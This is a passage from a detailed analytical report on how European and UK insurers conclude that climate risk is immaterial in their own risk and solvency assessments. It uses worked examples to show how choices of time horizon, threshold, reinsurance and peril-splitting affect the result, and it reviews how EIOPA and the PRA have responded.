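The difference may be real, since an insurer can hold shares in oil companies without insuring any, but it may also reflect uneven effort. DNB found that insurers took sustainability risks into account more often in investment decisions than in insurance decisions, and the PRA thought insurers needed to do more on underwriting.

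**Life and non-life insurers.** The reviews do not show that either group is more likely to call climate risk immaterial. In Luxembourg, a slightly larger share of life insurers mentioned climate risk in 2022 (83%, against 76% of non-life insurers), even though life insurers do not pay for storm damage. But the review covered only 29 life and 33 non-life insurers, so the gap would have closed if two or three more non-life insurers had mentioned it. In 2019, the share was higher among non-life insurers.

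According to the CAA, life insurers mainly consider climate risk when choosing investments, while non-life insurers project their future claims. A life insurer that finds the risk immaterial is therefore mostly judging its assets, and a supervisor checking that judgement needs to look at what the insurer owns.

**Captives** are the most likely to leave climate risk out of the ORSA. In Luxembourg, where most reinsurers are captives, only 14% of reinsurers mentioned it in 2022. The CAA's explanation is that the groups that own captives often have their own plans for the transition to a low-carbon economy, so a captive is not comparable with an ordinary reinsurer.

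This explains why a captive might not write much about climate risk, but it does not justify treating the risk as immaterial. A supervisor cannot tell from a manufacturer's plan to cut its emissions whether its captive could pay for a flood at the manufacturer's largest factory. A captive's risks may also be less varied than an ordinary insurer's, because it covers one group's sites. But a captive that covers only employees' accidents, for example, may have very little exposure. The CAA's figures do not separate the two cases, and the CAA considered that both kinds of captive have to address the question.

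**Small mutuals.** Many mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, are small and local. None of these reviews reports on them separately. The Irish review of 2024 covered life insurers, non-life insurers and reinsurers, and the Dutch one included only two small companies of any kind. In Germany, some of the smallest insurers may have had no duty to explain themselves.

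## How does an insurer reach the conclusion that climate risk is immaterial?

An insurer decides whether climate risk is material by estimating how much climate change could cost it and comparing that estimate with a threshold for the losses it considers important. It has to choose the threshold, how far ahead to look, and whether to count losses that its reinsurers will pay. It also has to decide whether to test each peril (a hazard such as flood or hail) separately, whether to assume that its business will change, and whether to rely on past claims or on projections of future hazards. There are good reasons for each option, but some can make a large risk look immaterial even if the insurer's calculations are correct.

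### How EIOPA sets out a materiality test

EIOPA's *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022) shows what a materiality test might look like. The guidance is optional and works through examples for a mock life insurer and a mock non-life insurer, according to Arendt's summary.

EIOPA's *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment* (2021) set out the method in draft. The insurer first describes its business, including the types of policy it sells and the period it is considering. It then lists the ways climate change could affect that business, whether or not they seem important. Finally, it judges how relevant each one is in the short, medium and long term, based on the size of the exposure, the effect of climate change on it and the probability of that effect.

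For the draft's mock non-life insurer, EIOPA averaged the figures of real companies with high exposure to natural catastrophes, then rounded and simplified them. It judged the company's short-term catastrophe risks as follows:

| Risk | Capital requirement | Effect of climate change / probability | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windstorm, Netherlands | €10m | low / low | No |
| Windstorm, Germany | €9m | low / low | No |
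| Windstorm, UK | €2.5m | low / low | No |
| Windstorm, France | €2m | low / low | No |
| Flood, Germany | €7m | medium / medium | Yes |
| Flood, UK | €3.3m | medium / medium | Yes |
| Flood, France | €1.4m | medium / medium | Yes |
| Flood, Poland | €0.9m | low / medium | Yes |

Whether a risk counts as material depends on how much climate change will alter it, not on how large it already is. Polish floods therefore count as material and Dutch windstorms do not, although the windstorms require 11 times as much capital. EIOPA found no consensus that climate change was affecting European windstorms, and cited research projecting that they will not get worse over most of Europe's land.

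Windstorms make up almost two thirds of the capital requirements in the table (€23.5m of €36.1m), so the analysis leaves out most of this insurer's catastrophe risk because of what climate scientists currently believe about wind. EIOPA expects new evidence to change that view. The table also has no numerical threshold, so a reader cannot tell how small the Polish exposure would have to be for the answer to be "no".

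### An invented example

An invented insurer with an explicit threshold shows more clearly how the choices affect the result. It has own funds (capital available to absorb losses) of €200m. It treats climate change as material if it would raise yearly weather claims by more than 5% of own funds, or €10m. Its weather claims are now €30m a year, of which reinsurers pay €20m, leaving it with €10m. Because of climate change, both the total and the insurer's share grow by 2% a year:

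*increase after t years = present claims × (1.02^t − 1)*

| Increase in yearly claims | After 3 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| After reinsurance | €0.6m | €8.1m |
| Before reinsurance | €1.8m | **€24.3m** |
| Before reinsurance, for each of three equal perils | €0.6m | €8.1m |

Only one of the six results is above €10m. The insurer could use any of the other five to conclude that climate risk is immaterial, and its supervisor would find no mistake in the arithmetic.

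### How far ahead to look

Three years is a sensible period for many purposes, because the board has a plan for those years and can act on what it learns, and because most property policies renew every year, which lets the insurer raise its prices. When EIOPA consulted on the draft guidance, several respondents objected that long-term scenarios did not match business plans of three to five years and would be of little use to managers. In its *Feedback Statement "Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment"* (2022), EIOPA accepted that the scenarios and the plans were hard to reconcile and wrote that the ORSA might need a new approach, but did not describe one.

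A short horizon can hide a large rise in claims because each assessment starts from a higher level than the last. If the invented insurer looks three years ahead, it finds that claims before reinsurance will rise by €1.8m. Three years later it repeats the assessment from the new level and again finds a small increase. Ten such assessments in a row would show increases of between €1.8m and €3.1m, all far below the threshold, but the total increase would be €24.3m.

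The names of the time horizons can also mislead. In its draft guidance, EIOPA used "medium term" for five to ten years and "long term" for anything beyond that, but in its earlier Opinion it had counted five to ten years as the short term. Unless an insurer gives the number of years, a report of no material risk "in the medium term" could therefore cover the next ten years or the next thirty.

### Where to set the threshold

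A percentage of own funds is a natural threshold, because own funds absorb the losses and a large insurer can bear a bigger loss than a small one. But no percentage is obviously correct. If the invented insurer had chosen 4% instead of 5%, its threshold would be €8m, and the 30-year increase after reinsurance (€8.1m) would be material.

The percentage also leaves out how close the insurer is to its regulatory minimum. If its solvency capital requirement is €195m, it has only €5m to spare. An unexpected loss of €8.1m would put it in breach, yet that loss would count as immaterial under its own test.

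Another problem is that the test compares one year's extra claims with capital that has to last for many years. If the insurer never raised its prices, the extra claims after reinsurance would total about €114m over the 30 years, more than half its own funds. It would probably raise prices long before then, but the immateriality finding would depend on its ability to do so, and the insurer should state this.

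### Before or after reinsurance

Claims after reinsurance are the obvious figure to use, because an insurer that ignored dependable reinsurance would report losses it is never likely to pay. EIOPA calculated the mock non-life insurer's capital requirements with and without reinsurance and found that reinsurance greatly reduced them, especially for windstorms in Germany and the Netherlands and floods in Germany. Most of the other analyses in the draft leave reinsurance out for simplicity, though EIOPA says insurers should take it into account where relevant.

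However, when an insurer uses the lower figure for a date 30 years away, it assumes that reinsurers will still be paying then. The result also depends on the type of contract. In the invented example, reinsurers pay two thirds of the claims, however large these become. If they instead pay at most €20m a year, the insurer bears the whole increase, and its claims after reinsurance rise from €10m to €34.3m. This increase of €24.3m is the same as before reinsurance, so the risk is material on either measure. Neither version of the example accounts for reinsurers raising their prices as their own losses grow.

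Some insurers had tested their dependence on reinsurance in their ORSAs for 2019. EIOPA describes one that combined a flood and a windstorm with the default of its largest reinsurer. Another assumed four European windstorms in a single year, with no reinsurance left by the fourth. An insurer can run tests like these without a climate model, and its board can use them to see how far a finding of immateriality depends on reinsurance.

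### One test or several

It makes sense to look at perils separately because climate change affects them differently. The European maps in EIOPA's draft show river floods becoming more common in Atlantic and continental regions but less common around the Mediterranean. An insurer that looked only at the total would not know where to cut back or raise prices.

A single combined test can also hide a problem if the insurer lets good results offset bad ones. In one of the draft's examples, the mock life insurer owns shares in companies that plan to produce more oil than a path consistent with the Paris Agreement allows, while their gas and coal power are in line with it. EIOPA assumes that the excess in oil is offset by the other two and treats the risk of climate lawsuits against the companies as immaterial for the share portfolio.

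Testing risks separately creates the opposite problem. If the invented insurer divides its €24.3m increase equally among flood, hail and windstorm, each accounts for €8.1m and passes as immaterial. If it then divides each peril among five countries, the 15 pieces average €1.6m. An insurer can make almost any risk count as immaterial by splitting it into small enough pieces and keeping the same threshold. It can avoid this by adding the pieces together before comparing them with the threshold.

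The mock life insurer's bonds nearly lead to this mistake. It has €2m in Portuguese corporate bonds, and EIOPA rates both the impact and the probability of climate effects from wildfire and water stress as high. But for both perils, and for flood, its answer on materiality is "No, exposed value is small". The company owns €66m of corporate bonds in total, and when EIOPA considers the whole portfolio, it concludes that physical risk is material in the long term. An insurer that assessed only the individual rows would have wrongly concluded that the risk was immaterial.

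An insurer that tests perils one by one also learns little about disasters that coincide. According to EIOPA, one scenario in the ORSAs for 2019 combined two perils, with a storm from the Baltic Sea and flash floods occurring within a week of each other.

An insurer can also leave a peril off its list. When EIOPA wrote the draft guidance, the standard formula for the capital requirement did not cover wildfire, although EIOPA reported in the draft that climate change was already affecting wildfires in southern, western and central Europe. EIOPA's *2023/2024 (Re)assessment of the Nat Cat Standard Formula* (2024) still lists wildfire, coastal flood and drought as perils being monitored, separate from those EIOPA reassessed, such as windstorm, hail and river flood. An insurer that takes its list of perils from the formula could therefore miss wildfire without judging it immaterial.

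### Today's business or tomorrow's

An insurer knows what it covers today but can mostly only guess what it will cover in 30 years, which is a fair reason to test the present portfolio. EIOPA found that nearly all of insurers' assessments in 2019 covered existing business and that few considered new business.

The draft guidance makes the same simplification in places. Its mock non-life insurer has €0.4m of property exposed to coastal flooding in the Netherlands. The probability that climate change will have an effect rises from low in the short term to high in the long term, but the value exposed stays at €0.4m, and the risk is judged immaterial each time. EIOPA notes that the company could adjust the value if it knew how its exposure would change.

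But the same mock insurer plans to sell more property cover against natural catastrophes. EIOPA therefore considers it important to understand the effects of climate change over the next 10 to 30 years, even though the policies renew after a short time.

Growth can also change the result for the invented insurer. If its portfolio grows by 1% a year, the extra claims from climate change after 30 years come to €10.9m net of reinsurance, above the €10m threshold. If its own funds also grow by 1% a year, the threshold rises to about €13.5m and the risk is immaterial again. The insurer would have to state both how fast it expects to grow and where the capital will come from.

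An insurer can also use its future plans to play down a risk. The mock non-life insurer expects hailstorms to affect its marine policies in the medium and long term, but it plans to sell fewer of those policies, so EIOPA's example treats the effect as immaterial. This is reasonable if the company carries out the plan. If it later changes the plan, it has to repeat the assessment.

### Past claims or projected hazards

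Past claims are useful because they come from the insurer's own customers and reflect the condition of the buildings and the terms of the policies. Climate models cannot easily predict damage to a particular street.

An insurer that uses its average past claims as the forecast has assumed that nothing will change, so it will find that climate change has no effect. One insurer was more careful in its ORSA for 2019. Its central case used the average of its past ten years of claims, but in its adverse case, claims moved over eight years towards the average for 2016–2018, when severe floods had pushed them up. This tested whether the insurer could cope if those bad years became normal, but not if floods became worse than any in its records.

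The mock non-life insurer decides how much money to set aside for claims by estimating future payments from the way past weather claims developed. EIOPA notes that this pattern may no longer be appropriate because of climate trends and changes in the seasons. The catastrophe settings in the standard formula can also become outdated. EIOPA has to reassess them only every five years, and it then submits any proposed changes to the European Commission, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Insurers May Face New Capital Rules for Climate Risk* (2025).

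Small changes in a projection's assumptions have large effects over decades. If claims grow by 2% a year, the invented insurer's claims after reinsurance are €8.1m higher in 30 years, compared with €14.3m higher if they grow by 3%. An insurer could probably find respectable research to support either rate, at least for some perils.

### The circularity

The invented insurer needs a growth rate to calculate that its claims will rise by €8.1m over 30 years. A credible rate has to be based on an assumption about how much the world will warm and how this will affect floods and storms. Deriving a rate this way is already a simple form of climate scenario analysis. An insurer that finds climate risk immaterial doesn't have to run long-term scenarios, but it may need to do a simple version of that analysis to find out whether it is exempt.

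In its own draft, EIOPA did part of a scenario analysis to conclude that a mock life insurer didn't need to do one for climate lawsuits. To decide whether such lawsuits were a material risk to the insurer's investments, EIOPA used free software to compare the production plans of the companies the insurer invests in with a path that meets the Paris goals. It acknowledged that this comparison was part of the scenario analysis and that it was introducing it early to complete the materiality assessment. It concluded that the risk was currently immaterial.

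An insurer can avoid some of this circularity by making a rough estimate of future hazards during the screen itself, which takes far less work than projecting its whole balance sheet under two warming scenarios.

An insurer can also work backwards from its threshold. The invented insurer's claims after reinsurance would have to grow by about 2.3% a year to rise by €10m in 30 years, so if the insurer calls the risk immaterial over that period, it is in effect predicting slower growth. If it measures claims before reinsurance, the limit is just under 1% a year. It still needs some view of future hazards, but only enough to judge whether growth is likely to exceed the limit, and a supervisor can compare that judgement with published projections.

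The circular reasoning is hardest to escape for an insurer that writes "low impact, low probability" and gives no figures. Even if an insurer maps its exposures, as EIOPA suggests, comparing them with today's flood zones shows only which houses could flood now.

### Avoidance, missing data or a short horizon?

EIOPA deliberately leaves most of these choices to insurers. Some respondents to its consultation feared that companies would treat the guidance as binding and copy its methods blindly. EIOPA replied in its feedback statement that a diversity of approaches was important and that each insurer should choose one that suited its own risks. Lowet (2022), a lobbyist on EU affairs, questioned in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA* why EIOPA was issuing guidance before the law required the analysis. She also quoted the view of EIOPA's industry stakeholder group that a company's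 own view of its risks is essential for running the business.

They have a point, because a fixed threshold of 5% of own funds, for example, would be far too generous for an insurer that is close to its regulatory minimum. But the freedom to choose also makes it hard to know why an insurer chose as it did. An insurer could submit the same report whether it picked a three-year horizon to avoid further work, because it had no data for later years, or because it uses three years for everything else in the ORSA.

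**A short horizon** is the easiest of these to detect, provided the insurer states it. The supervisor can ask for the same calculation over 30 years. If the answer changes, the result depended on the horizon, though this doesn't show why the insurer chose it. A short horizon is not in itself a sign of avoidance, since it was also common among the insurers that did quantify climate risk in their ORSAs for 2019.

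**Missing data** can be a real obstacle. EIOPA accepted in 2022 that data might be scarce or poor, and in 2025 it still listed the availability of data and loss models as a challenge for insurers and supervisors. If an insurer says it lacked data, a supervisor can check by asking which data the insurer needed and whether similar companies got them. This justification should become weaker as free tools spread. EIOPA, for example, has developed an interface to make the open-source catastrophe model CLIMADA easier to use.

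**Deliberate avoidance** is much harder to show, because it requires evidence of what the insurer knew or wanted. One possible clue is that an insurer uses flood projections to set its prices but relies on past claims in its ORSA. Another is that what it tells its supervisor conflicts with what it tells the public. EIOPA asks supervisors to expect the climate information in the ORSA report to be consistent with the insurer's public disclosures, while recognising that the two have different purposes. Even a clear conflict might only mean that two departments had not spoken.

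The published evidence does not show which of the three explanations applies to any particular insurer, or how common each one is. Supervisors' summaries list reasons and weaknesses, but do not connect them to individual companies' data and methods. A supervisor with the full file can often tell a short horizon from a lack of data. To prove avoidance, it would probably need evidence such as an earlier draft showing that the insurer had looked 30 years ahead and found a material loss before it shortened the horizon.

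## When is that conclusion justified?

An insurer can be right to call climate risk immaterial. Some companies would lose little even in a much warmer world, and others could probably raise their prices in time to cover the extra claims. Low exposure is fairly easy to demonstrate, but the ability to adapt is harder because it depends on how customers, reinsurers and governments behave.

### The insurers' case

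AMICE, the association of Europe's mutual and cooperative insurers, set out the case in detail in *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021), its response to EIOPA's draft Opinion.

Their main argument is that climate change is gradual and insurers can keep up with it. Most non-life policies last a year. If floods become more common, the insurer can charge more at the next renewal, change the terms, buy more reinsurance or move its investments. According to AMICE, insurers already update their premiums and reserves from recent claims, so prices reflect any change in the weather without a separate climate model.

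Some customers adapt too, such as greenhouse owners who now use tempered glass after hail damage, and governments can raise flood defences as the sea rises. Some effects may also offset each other. A life insurer might pay more claims after heatwaves but fewer after mild winters.

Exposure also varies widely between insurers. One that covers legal fees or dental treatment faces much less risk from storms than one that covers roofs. AMICE argued that insurers without significant climate risks should not have to run climate scenarios.

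The last argument is that long-term scenarios are not useful. Insurers' strategies rarely cover more than ten years, and AMICE called any quantitative outlook beyond that "pure speculation" and said other developments would overshadow it. It also warned that speculative scenarios can give companies a false feeling of control. This argument fits the Solvency II definition of materiality quite well, provided a 30-year scenario would not change any of the board's decisions.

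AMICE allowed for an exception, a "global cascade of tipping points", in which the climate could change too fast for insurers to keep up. It also agreed that long-term climate risks are relevant to the ORSA, and objected mostly to quantifying them.

### The Bank of England's test

The best evidence on these arguments comes from the Bank of England's 2021 exercise, which Woods drew on in his letter to firms. The Bank asked the largest UK banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years in three scenarios, and to explain how they would respond. The insurers included companies with about 60% of the UK non-life market and 65% of the life market. The table shows some of the findings from the Bank's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022).

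| Scenario | Warming by year 30 | Fall in value of insurers' investments |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act early | 1.8°C | 8% |
| Governments act ten years late | 1.8°C | 11% |
| Governments take no further action | 3.3°C | 15% |

In the scenario with no further action, non-life insurers also expected their average yearly losses to rise by about 50% on UK business and 70% on US business.

*Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (Claus, 2022), a speech by a Bank of England official, reported that losses looked manageable for both life and non-life insurers in all three scenarios. In the scenario with no further climate action, insurers' profits were about £1.2 billion a year lower. This is good evidence for the insurers' case, especially since the exercise assumed that they kept the same business and investments for 30 years, when in reality they would probably adapt and avoid some of the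 losses.

On the other hand, the exercise did not try to measure the full effect on insurers' capital, and the insurers probably underestimated UK floods. Bank of England staff found that the increase in UK losses could be up to four times as large as the insurers had projected. Claus said total losses could be up to double the projection, which is consistent with the staff's finding. If losses are 100 a year today, the insurers projected a rise of 50, to 150. A rise four times as large would be 200, taking losses to 300, which is double the projected total.

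### Who would bear the losses?

Non-life insurers told the Bank of England that households and businesses would ultimately bear most of the cost of higher claims, because they would pay higher premiums or find it harder to get cover. In the scenario with no further action, about 7% of the UK households they insured could end up without insurance. These households might also struggle to remortgage their homes.

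Life insurers' investments would lose about £200 billion in the same scenario. Policyholders would bear much of this, for example through lower pension savings, and other features of the balance sheet would absorb some. Together these would cover about 90% of the loss, leaving insurers with roughly £20 billion of it.

Insurers also wanted the state to keep sharing the risk. At the time of the exercise, Flood Re, a publicly supported pool that reinsures homes against flooding, was due to end in 2039 under UK law. Insurers supported keeping such a pool and extending it to homes built after 2009.

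So insurers could stay solvent partly because other people paid. An immateriality finding can still be correct, since the ORSA is about risks to the insurer. But an insurer that expects to price out 7% of its customers expects to lose business, which could well influence its board's decisions. The PRA also has a duty to help protect policyholders, so it has reason to care about a loss that barely affects the insurer's capital.

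These are projections, and companies may behave differently in a real crisis. Records of premiums, reinsurance terms and cancelled policies after severe floods would be a more direct test of whether insurers can adapt as they expect.

### When raising prices is not enough

In the Bank of England's scenarios, physical risks grow smoothly, which is when yearly repricing works best. Claus warned that a more sudden change in the weather or the law could leave insurers with premiums and reserves that are too low. An insurer can raise its prices next year, but it still has to pay this year's claims from the premiums it has already charged.

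Recent claims can also lag behind a changing risk. If expected claims grow by 2% a year and an insurer bases its prices on the average of the past ten years, its prices will cover only about 90% of expected claims. If claims grow by 5% a year, they will cover about 77%. The insurer can correct for this by projecting the trend forward, as many do.

Rare disasters are harder to assess. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90%. If climate change doubles the yearly risk to 2%, that chance is still about 82%. Ten years without a flood are therefore very weak evidence about whether the risk has doubled. To detect the change, the insurer needs flood models or evidence from other places. It cannot rely on its own claims records, contrary to what AMICE suggests.

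Even an insurer that knows the right price may not be able to charge it. A hypothetical company insures 10,000 homes for €500 each. On average, €400 of this pays for claims and €100 for fixed costs, which total €1 million a year. If claims double to €800 per home, the company needs to charge €900 to break even.

If 30% of its customers leave rather than pay, the fixed costs fall on fewer people and the price has to rise to about €943, or to €1,050 if 60% leave. This assumes that the customers who leave are no safer than those who stay. If people on high ground leave first, the average claim goes up and the insurer has to raise its price again.

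Now suppose that nobody leaves, but the government caps the premium at €600. The insurer collects €6 million and pays out €9 million, so it loses €3 million a year until it can stop selling the policies. An insurer that relies on repricing should therefore show how many customers would accept the higher price, and what it would do if it could not charge that price.

### When reinsurance is not enough

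Reinsurance is a good reason not to worry about a single disaster this year, provided the contract is large enough and the reinsurer can pay. It is a weaker reason not to worry about the next 30 years, because reinsurance contracts are often renewed yearly and reinsurers can raise their prices or withdraw, just as insurers can. An insurer that relies on being able to reprice its own policies cannot consistently assume that its reinsurers will never raise their prices.

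Yet many insurers seem to have assumed roughly this. Non-life insurers planned to buy more reinsurance in the scenario with no further action, but Claus reported that few had considered how higher reinsurance prices would affect their long-term profits, or the greater risk to reinsurers themselves. When the Bank of England asked them to suppose their losses were twice as large, they again said they would buy more reinsurance, and also charge their customers more. If many insurers bought more reinsurance at once, its price would probably go up.

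EIOPA's warning against concluding too early that reinsurance makes climate risk immaterial is therefore reasonable. It says that disasters could push reinsurers into default, or that cover could become too expensive for smaller insurers in some markets. The price matters even if the reinsurer always pays. An insurer that makes a profit of €2 million a year after spending €3 million on reinsurance would lose €1 million a year if the price doubled and it could not pass the increase on to customers.

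An insurer can answer this objection by testing its plans with less reinsurance, as some did in their ORSAs for 2019, or with the same amount at a much higher price. If the insurer would still be comfortably profitable, reinsurance is not what makes the risk look small.

### Investments and long-term promises

The repricing argument works poorly for much of life insurance. A company that has promised someone a fixed pension for 30 years cannot raise the price each year. It can sell investments that look risky, but if other investors have already noticed the risk, it will have to accept a lower price.

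AMICE replied that markets are well aware of climate change, so asset prices already reflect it. This may well be true, but the risk remains. If investors expect a modest carbon tax and the government introduces a very high one, shares in heavy polluters will fall, even though their earlier price fairly reflected what people knew. EIOPA (2024) also cautioned that older price data might not capture transition risk well enough, and considered it important to combine it with forward-looking analysis.

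Insurers that look only three to five years ahead could miss large losses that appeared in the Bank of England's exercise. In the scenario where governments acted late, the value of insurers' investments fell sharply between years five and ten, just after a typical business plan ends. The Bank assumed that investors would not anticipate the new policies. If they did, prices could fall sooner, perhaps within the period the plan covers.

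How much this matters depends on what the insurer sells. Customers generally bear the investment losses on unit-linked savings, whose value rises and falls with a fund. In the exercise, shareholders bore the smallest share of losses on these products and a larger share on annuities, which pay a regular income. A company that sells mostly unit-linked savings therefore has a better case for calling climate risk immaterial than one that sells annuities, although its fee income may fall when customers' funds shrink.

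### Would a longer view change any decisions?

The Bank of England's results give some support to AMICE's doubts about long-term analysis. Participants typically followed their existing climate plans in all three scenarios rather than tailoring their responses to each one. Their estimates were also very uncertain. For the same corporate customers, the most cautious loss estimates were on average about ten times as high as the least cautious.

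However, the exercise did produce findings that a short-term analysis would probably have missed. Insurers had concentrated on the perils that cost them most today, but those that also examined smaller perils found that some could grow a lot. In the US, wildfire losses had the largest percentage increase of any peril. In 2024, EIOPA found that EU insurers were increasingly using climate findings from their ORSAs in strategic decisions, but it did not say how many of these findings came from looking beyond five years.

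Neither missing data nor uncertainty about a loss 30 years from now shows that the loss is small. A wide range of possible losses makes it harder to rule out a large one.

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, argues in its *Response to EIOPA discussion paper on prudential treatment of sustainability risks* that multi-year assessments and "what-if" scenarios should stay in the ORSA because the capital requirement covers only one year. If insurers left long-term risks out of the ORSA because their business plans were too short, neither the ORSA nor the capital requirement would cover those risks.

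The short-horizon argument is most convincing for a company whose decisions are easy to reverse. If it sells yearly policies, holds bonds that mature in two or three years and could leave a market at little cost, it can wait and see. The argument is much less convincing for a company that is about to buy 30-year bonds, promise pensions or build its business around one stretch of coast.

### Two contrasting insurers

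Two invented companies show how much the evidence can differ. Each has €40 million of own funds and a solvency capital requirement of €20 million, so each has €20 million to spare.

The first is a legal-expenses insurer, which pays lawyers when its customers have disputes with employers, landlords or builders. It pays €20 million in claims a year, of which €0.4 million, according to its records, is for disputes after storms and floods. It owns €5 million of shares, and its other investments are government bonds that mature within three years.

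In a deliberately harsh test, weather-related disputes might increase fivefold, costing another €1.6 million a year. The shares might also lose 25% of their value, about as much as US shares lost in the Bank of England's scenario with no further action, costing €1.25 million. The total of €2.85 million is about 14% of the insurer's spare capital, and the insurer could raise its prices before the next year's claims. A loss of this size would probably not change any of its board's decisions.

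The company still has some things to check:

- **Its policy wording.** Some policies might pay for businesses to defend themselves against climate lawsuits. Several insurers told the Bank of England that they often pay such costs even when the lawsuit fails, and that the costs could be sizeable.
- **Its past claims.** It should compare a year with a major flood with an ordinary year, so that the €0.4 million does not come only from quiet years.
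- **How it finds customers.** If it sells its cover as an addition to home insurance and 7% of households lose their home insurance, it could lose about 7% of those sales.

If none of these reveals a much larger exposure, a page or two of explanation with the figures would be enough to support a finding of immateriality. Two long-term warming scenarios would add little.

The other company insures homes in a single river valley. It expects to pay €10 million in claims a year, including €2 million for floods. If it applied the UK average from the Bank of England's exercise, it would expect flood claims to rise by 50%, or €1 million, which it could probably recover by raising premiums slightly.

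But the average is a poor guide for a local company. In the exercise, 10% of postcode districts accounted for two thirds of the increase in losses on UK retail insurance, so the average increase per district was about 18 times as large there as elsewhere. In the worst-affected 5% of postcodes, average yearly flood losses rose by 548%. If the valley were in that 5%, the insurer's flood claims would rise by about €11 million and its total claims would more than double. A national insurer could offset losses in one valley with business elsewhere, but this company could not.

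To justify calling climate risk immaterial, a home insurer would need to show where the houses it covers are and how likely they are to flood in future, with and without planned improvements to flood defences. It would also need to estimate how many customers would stay if prices doubled, and test whether it could survive a severe flood with less reinsurance. The evidence might be reassuring, for example if most of the homes are on high ground or a public scheme pays for flood damage. If there is such a scheme, the insurer should also say what would happen if it ended.

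Without such evidence, the company should treat the risk as material. It may still be able to cope by raising prices, but that is a plan for managing the risk, and the company needs the long-term scenarios to find out whether the plan would work.

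## How have supervisors pushed back, and has it changed the results?

Supervisors have pushed back mainly by asking insurers for better reasons when they call climate risk immaterial. EIOPA wants those reasons in the ORSA report. Since December 2025, the PRA has expected every firm to do some scenario analysis before it decides whether climate risk is material. Insurers now run far more climate scenarios than they did in 2019, but it is much less clear that they judge materiality better.

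### Should an insurer have to explain a small risk?

Insurance Europe objected in 2022 that insurers do not have to prove any other risk immaterial. The objection has some force, since a home insurer does not explain in its own risk assessment why a fall in the price of copper would do it little harm. If it had to account for every risk it left out, its board would have less time for the risks that matter. Asking for an explanation only about climate change can also look like a presumption of guilt.

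EIOPA did not address this objection in its 2022 summary of the 22 responses to its draft guidance, although it published its replies to individual respondents separately. The PRA gives a good answer in *Supervisory statement 5/25* (2025), or SS5/25, its new expectations on climate risk for banks and insurers. It argues that firms assessing climate risk cannot rely on the kind of historical data and experience they have for other risks.

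An insurer that has paid for six stolen caravans in twenty years can show from its claims records alone that caravan theft is a small risk. Past claims are not enough to show this for rare disasters whose probability is changing, so the insurer also has to explain why it considers the risk small.

Missing historical data does not fully explain why insurers call climate risk immaterial, though, because other risks also have poor data. *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a PRA stress test found general insurers resilient but flagged weaknesses in cyber data. If poor data were the whole reason, insurers should also have to explain why cyberattacks are immaterial to them.

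The PRA also repeats its argument that either physical or transition risks will grow. It seems fair to ask an insurer that expects to escape both why it would be an exception.

Insurance Europe's objection also makes the duty sound more unusual than it is. Under EIOPA's earlier report on the ORSA guidelines, insurers already had to justify calling a risk immaterial if their supervisor asked. The PRA's *PS25/25* (2025), the policy statement that accompanied SS5/25, confirmed that UK banks must similarly be able to show on request how they judged whether risks were material, including risks they dismissed. The PRA presented this as consistent with its existing guidance on banks' capital assessments.

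EIOPA's Opinion adds that an insurer judging climate risk immaterial must give its reasons without being asked, which is a much smaller burden than proving that the judgment is right. The PRA expects firms with little or no material climate risk to face relatively low costs in demonstrating this.

However, the PRA sided with Insurance Europe on whether insurers should have to volunteer their reasons. A consultation respondent asked whether an insurer would need an impact assessment to justify leaving climate scenarios out of its ORSA. The PRA replied that it did not expect insurers to explain immaterial risks in the ORSA, only why they had accepted any material ones. A UK insurer can therefore keep its reasons for finding climate risk immaterial on file until someone asks, whereas an EU insurer must send them to its supervisor.

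This saves some paperwork but makes the supervisor's job harder. As in Luxembourg, if an ORSA doesn't mention climate risk, the supervisor can't tell whether the insurer examined it carefully or not at all.

### How the PRA's process works

SS5/25 replaced the PRA's 2019 expectations on 3 December 2025. Under it, a firm first works out how climate change could affect its business, then manages the risks in proportion to their importance. The PRA expects every firm, whatever its size, to carry out the first step, which includes the materiality screen.

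The firm first lists the ways climate change could cause it losses, such as more frequent floods or a carbon tax. For each one, it works out which of its ordinary risks would change, which lines of business would suffer and how soon. It must record its methods, assumptions and data in enough detail for someone else to challenge them.

The firm then supports this assessment with scenario analysis. The PRA wants the firm to consider its current balance sheet, how that might change and whether its business model would remain viable. The firm should also run either a sensitivity analysis, which changes key assumptions to see how far the result moves, or a reverse stress test, which starts from the firm's failure and works back to the events that could cause it.

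The analysis can be simple. A small insurer might describe a future with heavier rain and ask its underwriters to estimate the cost. The PRA considers such descriptive scenarios more suitable than precise calculations for distant risks. It therefore partly agrees with AMICE that any quantitative outlook beyond ten years is speculation, but insurers still have to think about those years.

A simple analysis can still go wrong, as it would if the river-valley insurer in the earlier example relied on the UK average for flood losses. The PRA asks firms to assess physical risk in enough geographic detail to capture effects that a broad scenario could miss, such as flooding at individual properties, so using only the national average would fall short.

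The PRA also makes it harder to dismiss a risk by choosing a short horizon. When a firm decides how far ahead to look, it has to consider how long it will hold its investments, how long its insurance obligations will last and how long it would take to change its business. A company that pays pensions may have to look several decades ahead, while a dental insurer could probably justify looking only a few years ahead.

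Some respondents objected that distant scenarios do not help with near-term decisions. The PRA answered that markets can react now to what investors expect to happen later. If investors become convinced that a government will tax carbon heavily in 2040, shares in polluting companies could fall this year. An insurer holding those shares would lose money within its usual planning horizon, but would have to look much further ahead to see the loss coming.

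Next, the board reviews and agrees the list of material climate risks, which goes into the firm's risk register. The board also decides when to look at the list again and sets triggers for an earlier review. The firm must make a senior person responsible for climate risk, with objectives that count towards their appraisal and pay.

A well-chosen trigger could solve a problem with the invented insurer whose €30 million of yearly weather claims grew by 2% a year. Each of its three-year assessments showed a rise far below its €10 million threshold, even though the total rise was far above it. Suppose its board had asked for a review once claims had risen by €10 million since the first assessment. The trigger would have gone off after about 15 years:

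*€30m × (1.02^t − 1) = €10m, so t ≈ 14.5*

The PRA does not require a cumulative trigger like this one, so a board could choose much less useful triggers. For example, they might all concern this year's claims and miss the gradual rise again.

Finally, the firm must be able to explain its judgements to the PRA or provide evidence for them. If it finds the risks less material, it can use simpler tools to manage them, provided it understands the tools' limits and interprets the results prudently.

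### Scenarios before or after the decision

Under EIOPA's Opinion, an insurer first decides whether climate risk is material and runs long-term scenarios only if it is. The PRA instead expects insurers, in SS5/25, to use some scenario analysis to make that decision and to do more if the risk turns out to be material.

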